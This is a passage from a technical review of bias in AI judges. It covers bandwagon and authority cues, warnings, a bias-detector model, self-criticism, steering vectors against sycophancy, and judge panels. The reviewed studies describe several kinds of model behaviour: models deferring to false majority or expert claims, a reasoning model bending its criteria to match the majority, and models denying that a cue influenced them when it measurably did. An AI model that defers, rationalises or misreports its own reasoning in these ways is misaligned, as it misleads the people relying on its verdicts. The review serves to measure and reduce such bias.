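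An instruction can reduce one bias and increase another. Soumik scored each bias from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no preference. Telling the judges to reason first lowered Claude's preference for formatted text from 0.68 to 0.49 but raised GPT-4o's preference for answers lengthened with filler from −0.04 to 0.26.

### Claims about what most people think

Researchers have tested bandwagon cues more often than user opinions. A bandwagon cue is a sentence in the prompt claiming that most people prefer one of the answers. *When Truth Is Overridden* found that small models followed opinions attributed to other people less than the user's own.

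In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave five judges prompts with bandwagon cues, which claimed that a majority favored the wrong answer. Two of the judges were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, fell from 73% to 37% accuracy on one set of preference pairs. In its written reasoning, it typically began by assessing the answers independently, then changed the criteria until they supported the majority.

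Reasoning seems to offer some protection. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no more robust on preference pairs, but their figures allow eight comparisons between a reasoning model and a related model without reasoning training. The reasoning model lost less accuracy in seven of them. The reasoning models still lost 12 to 44 points, so asking a judge to reason first is not enough.

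Wang and colleagues then tested three additions to the prompt on a different set of preference pairs. One was a warning that included the sentence "Don't let popular opinions sway your judgment." Another asked the judge to check its own reasoning for bias without naming any. The third gave five worked examples of a judge ignoring a majority. The average accuracy of the five judges was:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
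|---|---|
| No bandwagon cue | 64% |
| Bandwagon cue only | 47% |
| Cue and general self-check | 57% |
| Cue and warning | 66% |
| Cue and worked examples | 74% |

The warning seems to have cancelled the cue's effect, but accuracy with the worked examples is suspiciously high. Judges given both a false claim and the examples were 10 points more accurate than judges given neither. The examples may have improved their judging in general, but the cue always named the wrong answer, so a judge could also have gained accuracy by voting against the majority. The same may have happened with the warning for GPT-4o, which scored 65% without the cue and 72% with both the cue and the warning.

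The warning did not help on chemistry questions, where the cue had not lowered average accuracy in the first place. Accuracy averaged 50% with or without the cue and 48% with the warning added.

### The Reasoning-based Bias Detector

If a judge can't recognise its own bias, a second model might do so. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, trained a detector for this purpose. It works alongside the judge as follows:

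1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, along with any biasing cue, and returns a verdict.
2. The detector reads the same material, the verdict, the name of the judge model, and definitions of the biases it should look for.
3. It writes an analysis that compares the answers and considers how easily this judge might be influenced, then ends with "Yes" for bias or "No" for none.
4. After a "No", the verdict stands. After a "Yes", the judge reads the question again together with the analysis and decides whether to change its verdict.
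5. The detector checks the new verdict, and the cycle repeats until it returns "No" or reaches a set limit.

In an example from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, GPT-4o-mini chose the shorter of two answers about the thymus after reading that 90% of people preferred it. It then received an analysis from a bias detector, which described the other answer as more detailed and suggested that a small model might rely on the majority. GPT-4o-mini switched to that answer, which was the correct choice. But the detector had only inferred the cause of the first choice, and its analysis also included the possibility that GPT-4o-mini had favored brevity.

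To train the detector, Yang and colleagues gave judges each question with and without a cue, and labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right without the cue and wrong with it. A larger reasoning model wrote an analysis of each case, and the team kept only the analyses that reached the correct label. They used about 1,670 of these to train four detectors with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

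The table shows the average gains, in percentage points, for eight judges working with the 8-billion-parameter detector. "Right both times" is the share of questions that the judge answered correctly both with and without the cue.

| Bias | How the test introduced it | Accuracy | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Reduced the right answer to its final result and left the wrong one long | +37.2 | +26.2 |
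| Position | Swapped the order of the answers | Not a target | +7.2 |
| Bandwagon | Claimed that 90% of people preferred the wrong answer | +9.9 | +4.1 |
| Sentiment | Gave the right answer a negative tone and the wrong ones a positive tone | +8.5 | +5.9 |

In the bandwagon test, only 4.1 of the 9.9 points came from questions that the judge also answered correctly without the cue. The other 5.8 came from questions it got wrong even when nobody mentioned a majority, so undoing the majority's influence can't explain them. A second look may have helped the judge in general, or the detector may have revealed the answer, because telling a judge that its verdict for B was biased suggests that the answer is A.

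Two further results count against that second explanation. GPT-4o's accuracy with the cue rose from 51.8% to only 53.6% when it received the detector's "Yes" or "No" alone, but reached 59.0% when it also received the analysis, so it was not just switching sides whenever the detector reported bias. Yang and colleagues also tried the detector on cases where the majority was always right, and it still identified bias reliably. A version trained on the labels without the analyses misclassified most of these cases.

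On bandwagon tests built from two other benchmarks, the same detector improved accuracy by only about 2 points, while the largest detector improved it by 5 to 7. Larger judges such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more likely to keep a verdict after the detector flagged it.

Still, the detector did better than a simple warning. Llama 3.1 70B was right in 65.6% of the bandwagon cases with no help, 66.4% with a warning, and 71.0% with the detector.

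### Warnings and self-criticism in newer judges

More recent models may not need a separate detector. Yin and colleagues had three judges criticise and then reconsider their own verdicts, and compared this with a specific warning and with the detector. They used the same bandwagon test and added an authority test, in which another model attached invented citations to the wrong answer and made the right answer sound casual or hesitant. The table shows each judge's accuracy.

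| Judge | Cue | Standard prompt | Warning | Detector | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Bandwagon | 95.4% | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Bandwagon | 88.4% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Bandwagon | 90.2% | 95.8% | 92.6% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Authority | 78.8% | 90.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Authority | 71.2% | 82.8% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
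| Gemma 4 26B | Authority | 51.0% | 74.8% | 61.8% | 65.6% |

The standard prompt already told the judges to avoid any potential bias, so the results for the warning measure the added benefit of naming a specific one. The judges mostly resisted the bandwagon cue without the warning, which left little room for improvement. On the authority cue, the warning added 12 to 24 points and did better than both kinds of second pass.

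In the authority test, Claude made 106 errors under the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them and self-criticism 28. Self-criticism did worse because the judge had to infer why it had reached its verdict, which a warning given in advance doesn't require. In one case, the judge had chosen an answer that cited a retracted paper linking vaccines to autism. When it reviewed the verdict, it identified the paper as fraudulent but concluded that it had chosen the answer for its relevance and so had not been biased.

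As in the earlier experiments, the cue always supported the wrong answer, so a judge that always chose the answer without citations would have scored 100% on authority. The questions also had known answers, and Yin and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to subjective tasks.

### Warnings that fail and warnings that overcorrect

For a warning to work, the judge has to detect the influence and correct for it by the right amount. It is doubtful that judges can detect it, since those in *The Silent Judge* never mentioned the source labels that changed their verdicts. Even a judge that detects a cue may not detect the cue's effect on its verdict.

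*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) asked models, after a forced choice, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. Where a cue had backfired, shifting the model's choices significantly in the opposite direction, the model identified the cue precisely and denied that it had made any difference in 78% of trials. A warning to ignore the cue would probably not help a model that already reports ignoring it.

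The same study shows that models can overreact to a cue. In triage dilemmas where a model already preferred one option, cues backfired 26.1% of the time when they pushed against that preference and 13.1% of the time when they supported it. On another set of moral dilemmas, only 0.2% backfired. A warning might make this overreaction more common, leading the judge to vote against whichever side the user favours.

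An opinion-swap test, which measures the warned judge's opinion shift, can tell a warning that fails from one that overcorrects. The invented judge described earlier votes for A in 52 of 100 debates when the user states no opinion. After a warning, it might behave in any of these ways:

| Effect of the warning | A's wins when the user favours A | A's wins when the user favours B | Opinion shift |
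|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 38 | +32 points |
| Removes the influence | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Overcorrects | 40 | 64 | −24 points |

Testing a judge only with opinions that favour the wrong side can make overcorrection look like success. Suppose A has the better argument in all 100 debates and the user always favours B. The overcorrecting judge is right 64 times, compared with 38 before the warning and 52 when it reads no opinion. Its bias becomes visible only when the user favours A and it is right just 40 times. The accuracy figures above for bandwagon and authority cues come from tests in one direction, so some of the reported gains could be overcorrection.

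*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a two-way bandwagon test that presents two opinions and swaps which one the majority supports. A model that consistently sides with the majority shows the bandwagon effect, and one that consistently sides with the minority shows the opposite, sometimes called the snob effect. As with any opinion shift, the experimenter should also check the flip rate.

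### What a warning can cost

Brown and colleagues ran the closest test of an instruction to ignore a stated verdict, using judges that could check another system's work with tools. Without a warning, an opinion that contradicted the judge's original verdict overturned 18% of correct verdicts and corrected 30% of wrong ones. With an instruction not to defer to a stated verdict, these figures fell to 5% and 12%.

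Whether the warning improves accuracy depends on how good the judge is. Suppose these rates apply to a judge that is right 80% of the time when nobody states an opinion:

accuracy without the warning = 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.30 ≈ 72%

accuracy with the warning = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.12 ≈ 78%

If a judge is right half the time on its own, the warning would lower its accuracy from 56% to about 54%. The warning would break even for a judge that is right about 58% of the time on its own. Nobody can do this calculation for a moral debate, but the operator may prefer an independent verdict anyway.

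Some corrections had little to do with deference. In one case, the judge had accepted a claim about a film list without being able to verify it. After reading the contrary opinion, it found an archived copy of the list, saw that the film was not on it and correctly changed its verdict. Telling the judge to treat disagreement as a reason to check again, but not as a reason to change its verdict, might preserve this benefit.

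Strong warnings can also make a judge less decisive. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested increasingly strict instructions not to reward answers for appearing to cite sources. When the answers had equivalent content, the strictest instructions stopped the commercial judges from picking winners based on citations, and the judges declared more ties. They still recognised clear errors at least 93% of the time. The risk of indecision was greater when both answers reached the right conclusion but one supported it more fully. Many moral debates are similar, since both positions may be reasonable and the judge has to compare how well each is supported. An operator should therefore count ties before and after adding a warning.

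A warning for a debate judge should also specify what the judge should still take from the user: "Ignore which side the user favours. Apply any criteria they set, and consider any facts they report." No published experiment appears to have tested such an instruction by reversing the user's stated opinion on the same debates. Christian and Mazor's results suggest that hiding the opinion, where possible, is still safer than warning the judge about it.

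## Steering the judge's internal activations

A developer who runs the judge on their own hardware can also change its activations while it processes a prompt by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes a particular behaviour more or less likely. Ideally, the vector would stop the judge from deferring to the user without affecting how it assesses the arguments. Several experiments have reduced deference this way in chat answers, but some of the vectors also changed responses that were already right.

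### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, often 30 or more. Each token has a list of a thousand or more activations, called the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds its own output to it. The standard way to build a steering vector is contrastive activation addition, which takes four steps:

1. Collect examples in which the model shows the unwanted behaviour and comparable examples in which it does not. For a judge, these could be verdicts that followed the user against the better argument and verdicts that resisted the user.
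2. Record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token before the answer.
3. Subtract the average for the unwanted behaviour from the average for the wanted behaviour.
4. When the model runs on a new prompt, multiply the difference by a chosen strength and add it at the same layer.

If h stands for the activations, v for the steering vector and α for the strength, then:

v = mean(h with the wanted behaviour) − mean(h with the unwanted behaviour)

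steered h = h + α × v

Averaging should cancel whatever varies randomly between the examples, such as their topic and length, but not a difference that is consistent across the collection. For instance, if most of the unwanted verdicts were for side A, the vector would also push the judge toward B.

Suppose a judge had only two activations and voted for the user's side whenever they added up to more than 6. In two debates it wrongly followed the user, with activations of (6, 2) and (4, 3), which average (5, 2.5). In two others it rightly resisted, with activations of (2, 1) and (0, 2), which average (1, 1.5). The steering vector is (1, 1.5) − (5, 2.5) = (−4, −1). The table shows its effect on two new debates.

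| New debate | No steering | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's side argued worse | (5, 2), total 7: votes for the user's side | (3, 1.5), total 4.5: votes against it | (1, 1), total 2: votes against it |
| User's side argued better | (5, 5), total 10: votes for the user's side | (3, 4.5), total 7.5: votes for the user's side | (1, 4), total 5: votes against it |

At half strength, the vector corrects the mistaken verdict and preserves the justified one, but at full strength it reverses both. A developer who tested only debates in which the user's side argued worse would see no difference between the two strengths.

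Developers try several layers and strengths because no formula gives the right ones. A vector that is too weak does nothing, and one that is too strong stops the model from producing sensible text. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) describe a heavily steered Qwen 3 32B that kept repeating "the truth that is the truth".

### A judge that prefers its own summaries

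The closest test on a judge concerns self-preference. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 each write a one-sentence summary of each of 1,000 news articles. Llama then judged which summary in each pair was better, seeing them in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs where the order changed its verdict. They used the majority vote of three other models (Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) as the reference verdict. They counted Llama's choice of its own summary as unjustified self-preference when the reference verdict favoured GPT-3.5's.

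Some steering vectors came from contrastive activation addition. Others came from optimisation, which starts from an arbitrary vector and repeatedly adjusts it to make the wanted verdict more likely and the unwanted one less likely. Both kinds were built from prompts that labelled each summary's author and from prompts that did not. The comparison methods were a warning about self-preference and preference tuning toward the reference verdicts. The table gives the published figures.

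| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Preference tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Optimised vector, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Averaged vector, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Averaged vector, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% |

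The first column of figures shows the share of unjustified verdicts that each method reversed. Three of the four vectors reversed 97%, preference tuning reversed about half, and the warning reversed none.

The other two columns are harder to interpret. *Breaking the Mirror* labels them as flip rates too, so lower figures should be better. But the warning reversed none of the unjustified choices, so it is unlikely to have reversed every justified one. Its figures look more like the share of verdicts that stayed the same. If that were true of the whole column, preference tuning would have overturned about 90% of the correct verdicts, although it was meant to teach the judge those verdicts. The table may mix the two measures, and the examples in the appendix don't settle whether it does.

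On either reading, steering changed many justified verdicts. The optimised vector without labels reversed about half of them. The averaged vectors reversed either 87% to 93% of the justified verdicts for Llama's summary or 77% to 80% of those for GPT-3.5's. Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that the vectors are unstable on justified verdicts. The simplest explanation is that the averaged vectors pushed the judge toward GPT-3.5's summary whether or not it was better.

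Even the 97% figure may overstate the improvement. When people checked the reference verdicts, they agreed with 80% of them overall, but with only 44% in the cases that counted as unjustified self-preference. In more than half of those cases, people apparently preferred the summary that Llama had originally chosen, so reversing the verdict made it worse by their standards. The prompt with author labels also told Llama to consider its own writing preferences, so some of the measured self-preference may have come from following that instruction.

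Most importantly, this experiment measured self-preference, not deference to an opinion, because the user never said which summary they liked. A vector that reduces a judge's preference for its own text could leave the effect of a user's opinion on its verdicts unchanged. It could even increase that effect if the judge had been relying on its own view to resist the user. The evidence on deference comes from experiments in which models answered questions instead of judging debates.

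### An expert's wrong answer

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, with about 8 billion parameters each, on 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In each prompt, one or two fictional experts endorsed a wrong answer. Every question appeared three times, once with each wrong option endorsed. The researchers tried six arrangements of the text on each model, for 30 combinations in total.

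Their method builds the steering vector from the words that most influenced the answer. It finds these words with integrated gradients, which estimate how much each token contributed to the model's choice. For prompts in which the model followed the expert, the researchers replaced the five most influential tokens with blanks and used the average difference in activations as the vector. Their formula adds this vector, but the vector points toward the influence of the removed tokens, so reducing that influence should require subtracting it. The plus sign in the formula may be a misprint.

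Steering reduced agreement with the expert in all 30 combinations. The average rate fell from 79.2% to 41.0% with two experts and from 62.3% to 35.8% with one. Llama 3.0 8B Instruct had the largest drop, from 96.1% to 25.1%. The smallest drop was 6.9 points.

The rates after steering look suspicious, though. The best results for four of the five models lie between 24.3% and 25.3%, and a model that guesses among four options would agree with the expert 25% of the time. Because every wrong option served as the expert's answer once, we can calculate what to expect from a model that ignores the expert completely:

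agreement with the expert = (1 − accuracy) ÷ 3

If such a model answered 65% of the questions correctly, it would agree with the expert in about 12% of cases (0.35 ÷ 3). An agreement rate of 25% corresponds to 25% accuracy, which is no better than chance. The steered models may still have followed some of the claims, or they may have been guessing or giving the same letter every time. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the similar rates as a sign that steering suppressed deference, but they do not report accuracy after steering.

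The way they tuned the method makes this problem more likely. They chose each model's layer and strength to minimize agreement with the expert on 72 of the test prompts, and a model that guesses does well on that criterion. A developer tuning a judge should instead choose the setting that most reduces the opinion shift without reducing accuracy on debates with a known answer.

### Agreement with true statements

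A vector built from agreement and disagreement could reduce sycophancy simply by making the model disagree more. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests for this by having the user take each side of a topic in separate conversations. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably deferring to the user, while one that agrees that the Earth is round but not that it is flat is probably expressing what it takes to be true.

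Buchan used 25 topics and told Llama 3 8B Instruct to answer like a friend in a casual chat. The steering vector was the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. It had its largest effect at layer 8 and almost none at layer 24.

On seven topics, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Its agreement with these statements averaged 93.2%, and steering reduced it by 88.9%. For comparison, its agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round and that vaccines do not cause autism, started at 95.7% and fell by 14.3%.

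The vector therefore affected sycophantic answers much more than factual ones, but it wasn't specific to sycophancy. A standard test using only the false versions of these facts would not have shown the damage, because the model already rejected them at least 94% of the time.

The results depended on the prompt. When Buchan replaced the casual instructions with a neutral question, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering. With the neutral question, the same vector reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, even at a lower strength than in the main test, compared with a drop of only 3% under the casual instructions. A judge's instructions are usually closer to the neutral prompt, so a judge might have little sycophancy to remove, and steering it with a vector built from casual conversations might do more harm than the main results suggest.

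Steering had a stronger effect on topics where the model more often agreed with both sides (a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones). The clearest exception was a moral question, the ethics of zoos. The model agreed with one side 73% of the time and the other 87%, which would normally indicate sycophancy, but steering reduced its agreement by 24% instead of the predicted 72%. Buchan suggests that the model may have a trained value on this topic that resembles sycophancy. One topic isn't enough to establish that, but it is a reason to test moral questions separately.

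Buchan also found that the activations for sycophantic and factual agreement varied along different directions, so the model did represent the distinction internally. But the steering vector overlapped about equally with both sets of directions, so steering with it could not separate the two kinds of agreement. Developers can therefore detect a distinction in a model's activations and still lack a way to control the behaviour.

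### Steering attention heads

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) had more success by steering smaller parts of the model. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions and then challenged each answer with a remark such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?"

To find a direction, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations h whether the model gives in:

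P(model gives in) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The weights point in the direction in which giving in becomes more likely, so steering pushes the activations the opposite way. Unlike contrastive activation addition, this method also measures how well each part of the model predicts the behaviour before steering. The researchers trained separate probes on the residual stream, on the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) and on individual attention heads.

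The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer after the challenge.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in the attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in the attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction in the feed-forward layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |

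Steering the heads worked best on both models, but the result for Gemma is weak. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions. If that is the size, Gemma went from abandoning 35 of 86 correct answers to 31 of 90, while Llama went from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is much more convincing. Steering helped Llama less on MMLU questions, where it reduced the rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, slightly less than the reduction to 58.3% from the instruction alone.

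Steering does not seem to have stopped the models from correcting wrong answers. The published accuracies before and after the challenge imply that Llama corrected about 25% of its wrong answers when challenged without steering and 22% with it, while Gemma's rate rose from about 24% to 39%. This is an encouraging sign that steering is selective, but the challenge contained no evidence, so the test can't show whether a steered model would still respond to a good refutation.

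Probes on Gemma's residual stream were 99.6% accurate, but steering there had almost no effect. The examples appear to include the model's second answer, which often opens with an apology when the model gives in. A probe could then score well by detecting the apology, and steering against it might change the answer's wording but not its content.

### A direction that did not hold up

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) avoided this problem by recording activations just before the second answer began. They tested Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B on trivia questions with four kinds of challenge, including simple doubt, claimed expertise and an emotional appeal. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, respectively.

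For each question on which a model had sometimes given in and sometimes held firm, the researchers took the difference between its average activations in the two cases, then averaged these differences across questions. They scored the resulting direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving in scores higher than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They decided in advance that a useful direction had to reach 0.70 on questions not used to compute it.

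In a pilot with Qwen, the direction scored 0.81 on the 52 cases used to find it. Each case had 1,536 activations, and with so many activations and so few cases, it is easy to find a direction that separates almost any two groups. On new questions, the score fell to about chance. In the full experiment, the best scores were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama. Randomly shuffling the labels gave scores averaging about 0.5, and Llama's score was within the range that shuffling could produce.

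The method did find a direction for whether the prompt contained a challenge at all, which scored 1.000 in both models, though the extra text would make such prompts easy to recognise. Aamir and Bin Adil had planned to try steering only if the direction they were looking for passed their test, so they did not run any. Their result covers very small models and one place in the residual stream, and it does not contradict the success with attention heads. But it shows why a developer should test a judge's steering vector on debates not used to build it, and compare its results with those of vectors built from shuffled labels.

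### Vectors taken from roles

Kelkar and colleagues tested whether existing vectors could avoid the work of collecting examples of sycophancy. They took vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge from a published library. Each vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays the role and when it responds as its usual assistant persona. They compared these with a vector built by contrastive activation addition from about 2,000 examples of sycophantic and honest answers.

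Their test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user stated a view and the model chose between two answers. These questions are closer to a moral debate than trivia questions are, though nobody presented arguments for the two sides. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B chose the user's answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B did so 84% of the time. The table shows how much steering changed these rates, in percentage points.

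| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Built from sycophancy examples | −8.9 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −9.6 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −8.7 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −9.3 | −4.4 |
| Random, at the roles' strength | +3.0 | −1.6 |

The role vectors matched the purpose-built vector on Gemma and came close on Qwen, except for the Judge vector. The Judge vector lowered Qwen's average log-odds for the user's answer from 3.00 to 1.30, but positive log-odds still favour that answer, so most of the choices stayed the same. Random vectors also lowered Qwen's log-odds, by 0.76 on average, which suggests that part of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

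Gemma's results have a different weakness. Before steering, it chose the option labelled A in 93% of cases. Every question appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose A would pick the user's answer 50% of the time. After steering, Gemma picked the user's answer about half the time, so the position of the answers may still have decided most of its choices.

To check whether steering had simply made the model contrary, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false statements. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, it gave the correct fact in all 16 cases, as it did without steering. With Devil's Advocate, it did so in 13, and the other three answers were unclear. This test was smaller than Buchan's and more lenient, because an answer could count as correct even if the model claimed to disagree. Another AI model graded the answers and was told which vector had produced each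 one.

A role's name doesn't reliably predict how its vector will affect sycophancy. Vectors for Scientist and Contrarian reduced sycophancy on both models, but the researchers had to add them on Gemma and subtract them on Qwen. Agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably make the models more sycophantic. The Judge vector therefore isn't necessarily a good choice for steering a model that evaluates answers.

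### Choosing between two replies

*Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the model compares two texts, as a judge does. Each of the 420 items contains a user's message and two replies, one principled and one flattering, and the model has to pick the better reply. In one item, a manager asks whether to write a positive review for an employee who did poor work during a divorce. The flattering reply praises the manager's empathy, and the principled one recommends honest feedback and separate support.

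The researchers built a steering vector for Qwen2.5 7B from 45 items and tested it on another 45. To build it, they recorded the model's activations on each item with the right choice added to the end of the prompt and again with the wrong one, then averaged the differences. Steering raised accuracy from 66.67% to a reported 75.76%. The second figure doesn't match a whole number of items out of 45, but the error breakdown implies that errors fell from 15 to 11.

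Pandey and colleagues report that the errors remaining after steering clustered in questions about belief and abstract thought, and conclude that abstract and ideological prompts are the most resistant to steering. This category's share of errors rose from 26.67% to 36.36%, but only because total errors fell from 15 to 11 while the category's count stayed at 4. An unchanged count of 4 errors is too little evidence to call the category resistant.

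The type of error changed more. Errors where the judge chose an emotionally reassuring reply fell from seven to two, while errors where it chose a reply that hedged to avoid disagreeing rose from four to seven. Steering may have removed the more obvious kind of agreement and left the subtle kind in place, although the model classified its own errors and the numbers are again small.

*Beacon* also tests prompts written to counter each model's typical errors. With these prompts, accuracy on 75 items fell from 93.33% to 61.33% for Gemma 2 27B and from 88% to 78.67% for Llama 3.1 8B. Only two of the twelve models improved. Mixtral 8x7B gained 1.33 points, and GPT-OSS 120B rose from 16% to 22.67%, but its low scores came mainly from answers in the wrong format. The steered Qwen model did not receive these prompts, so the results don't show that steering works better than prompting.

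### Steering a debate judge

Steering requires access to the judge's weights, because a developer has to record the model's activations to build a vector and insert code that changes them during each run to use it. Commercial services usually return only text, so their customers can't steer the model, although the provider could. Open-weight models are the practical choice for everyone else, and the smaller ones need only modest hardware. Buchan, for example, ran a compressed version of Llama 3 8B on an online notebook service.

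A vector is also specific to one model. Activations differ in size and meaning between models, so a developer who replaces the judge has to build and tune a new vector, and the same procedure may fail on the new model. When Buchan repeated the procedure on Mistral 7B, sycophantic agreement fell only from 96% to 85%.

None of these experiments measured opinion shift in a debate, and it may be hard to reduce by steering because it is a difference between two win rates. A fixed vector that pushed the judge toward side A would raise A's win rate both when the user favours A and when the user favours B, so the difference could stay the same. To reduce it, the vector has to act on something that both cases share, such as a general tendency to follow the user, and a judge may not have a single direction for that.

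A developer could look for a steering vector by running the judge on each debate with and without a user's stated opinion and keeping the cases where the opinion changed the verdict. The user should favour A in half of these cases and B in the other half, so that any preference for a side cancels in the average. The vector would be the average activation without the opinion minus the average with it. Irpan and colleagues' training on activations uses a similar comparison but changes the model's weights, so the correction can depend on the prompt, whereas a steering vector adds the same numbers to the activations every time.

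The final test should use new debates, including some with no user opinion, and compare the steering vector with random vectors of the same length. It should measure selectivity as well as the opinion shift. In the debates without an opinion, the judge has no user to defer to, so if steering changes more verdicts than rerunning the judge without steering would, it is altering how the judge assesses the arguments.

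## Using several judges instead of one

A developer can also combine the verdicts of several judges without changing the judges themselves. A judge panel usually consists of different models, but it can also be one model run several times or with several prompts. Like blinding, using a panel works with commercial models. Whether it weakens the influence of a stated opinion depends mainly on how many judges read the opinion and whether they react to it the same way.

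### Four panel designs

| Design | How the panel reaches a verdict | Do judges see each other's verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent voting | Each judge votes alone, and the majority wins | No |
| Averaged scores | Each judge scores both sides alone, and the side with the higher average wins | No |
| Review | A further judge reads the other judges' verdicts and reasons, then picks the best one or writes its own | Only the reviewer does |
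| Discussion | The judges read each other's verdicts and reasons and revise their own | Yes |

A discussion among judges needs a stopping rule. In *SLMJury* (2026), three judges discuss until they agree or have completed five rounds. If they still disagree, the majority decides.

Judges' scores can be averaged with the mean or the median. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), an evaluation tool, offers both, reports how widely the scores vary and flags outliers. If a user's opinion raises every judge's score for one side by half a point, the mean and the median both rise by the same amount. The median is safer when the opinion affects one judge strongly and the others not at all. Flagging outliers can mislead, because if the opinion shifts the scores of four judges out of five, the outlier is the judge it didn't affect.

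### What voting does to a shared opinion

Suppose that each judge is equally likely to vote for either side when the user states no opinion. When the user does state one, each judge votes for the user's side with probability 0.60. If three judges vote independently, the panel sides with the user when all three do or when exactly two do:

P(panel sides with the user) = 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

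With five judges, the probability is 0.683, and with 101 it is about 0.98. Majority voting amplifies a small, consistent advantage, whether it comes from a better argument or from the user's opinion.

The result changes if only one of the three judges reads the opinion. The other two both vote for the user's side a quarter of the time. Half the time they disagree, and the judge that read the opinion decides:

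P(panel sides with the user) = 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55

The table adds some other panels. The opinion shifts assume that the opinion has an equally strong effect whichever side the user favours.

| Panel | P(panel sides with the user) | Opinion shift |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, which reads the opinion | 0.600 | 20 points |
| Three judges, all read it | 0.648 | 30 points |
| Five judges, all read it | 0.683 | 37 points |
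| Three judges, two read it | 0.600 | 20 points |
| Three judges, one reads it | 0.550 | 10 points |
| Five judges, one reads it | 0.538 | 8 points |
| Three judges: one leans toward the user (0.6), one leans away (0.4), one ignores the opinion (0.5) | 0.500 | 0 |

A panel therefore helps when its members have different biases or when most of them are blinded. An operator who can blind two judges can usually blind the third, which lowers the probability to 0.50. The main reason to leave one judge unblinded is to check the rewriting. If that judge often disagrees with the others, the rewriting may have removed relevant facts along with the opinion.

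Voting amplifies the effect of a shared opinion most in close debates. If each judge votes for a side with probability p, a majority of three does so with probability 3p² − 2p³. A small change in p changes the panel's probability by about 6p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 1.5 when p is 0.5 and below 1 when p is under 0.21 or over 0.79. Suppose side A argued much better, so each judge votes for it with probability 0.90, and an opinion in favour of B lowers this to 0.80. The panel's probability of choosing A falls from 0.972 to 0.896, a drop of 7.6 points, compared with 10 for a single judge.

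These figures assume that the judges vote independently. If three judges always voted alike, the panel would side with the user with probability 0.60, the same as a single judge. Real panels probably fall between these two cases, so the amplification is likely to be smaller than in the table.

Different models can share a bias. In Parikh's experiment, a user's settled preference swayed nearly every model. The experiment tested chat answers, but if judges react similarly, a more varied panel will not cancel the effect. A mixed panel is more likely to help with source labels, because judges differ in how they react to them, as Popov's filename experiment showed. It may also help against self-preference, since at most a few of its members are likely to share a model family with a debater.

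### Judges that make the same mistakes

Even when nobody states an opinion, a panel gives less independent evidence than its size suggests, because judges tend to be wrong about the same cases. Researchers often summarise this with an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The panel has n effective votes if the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but only one if the judges always make the same mistakes (ρ = 1).

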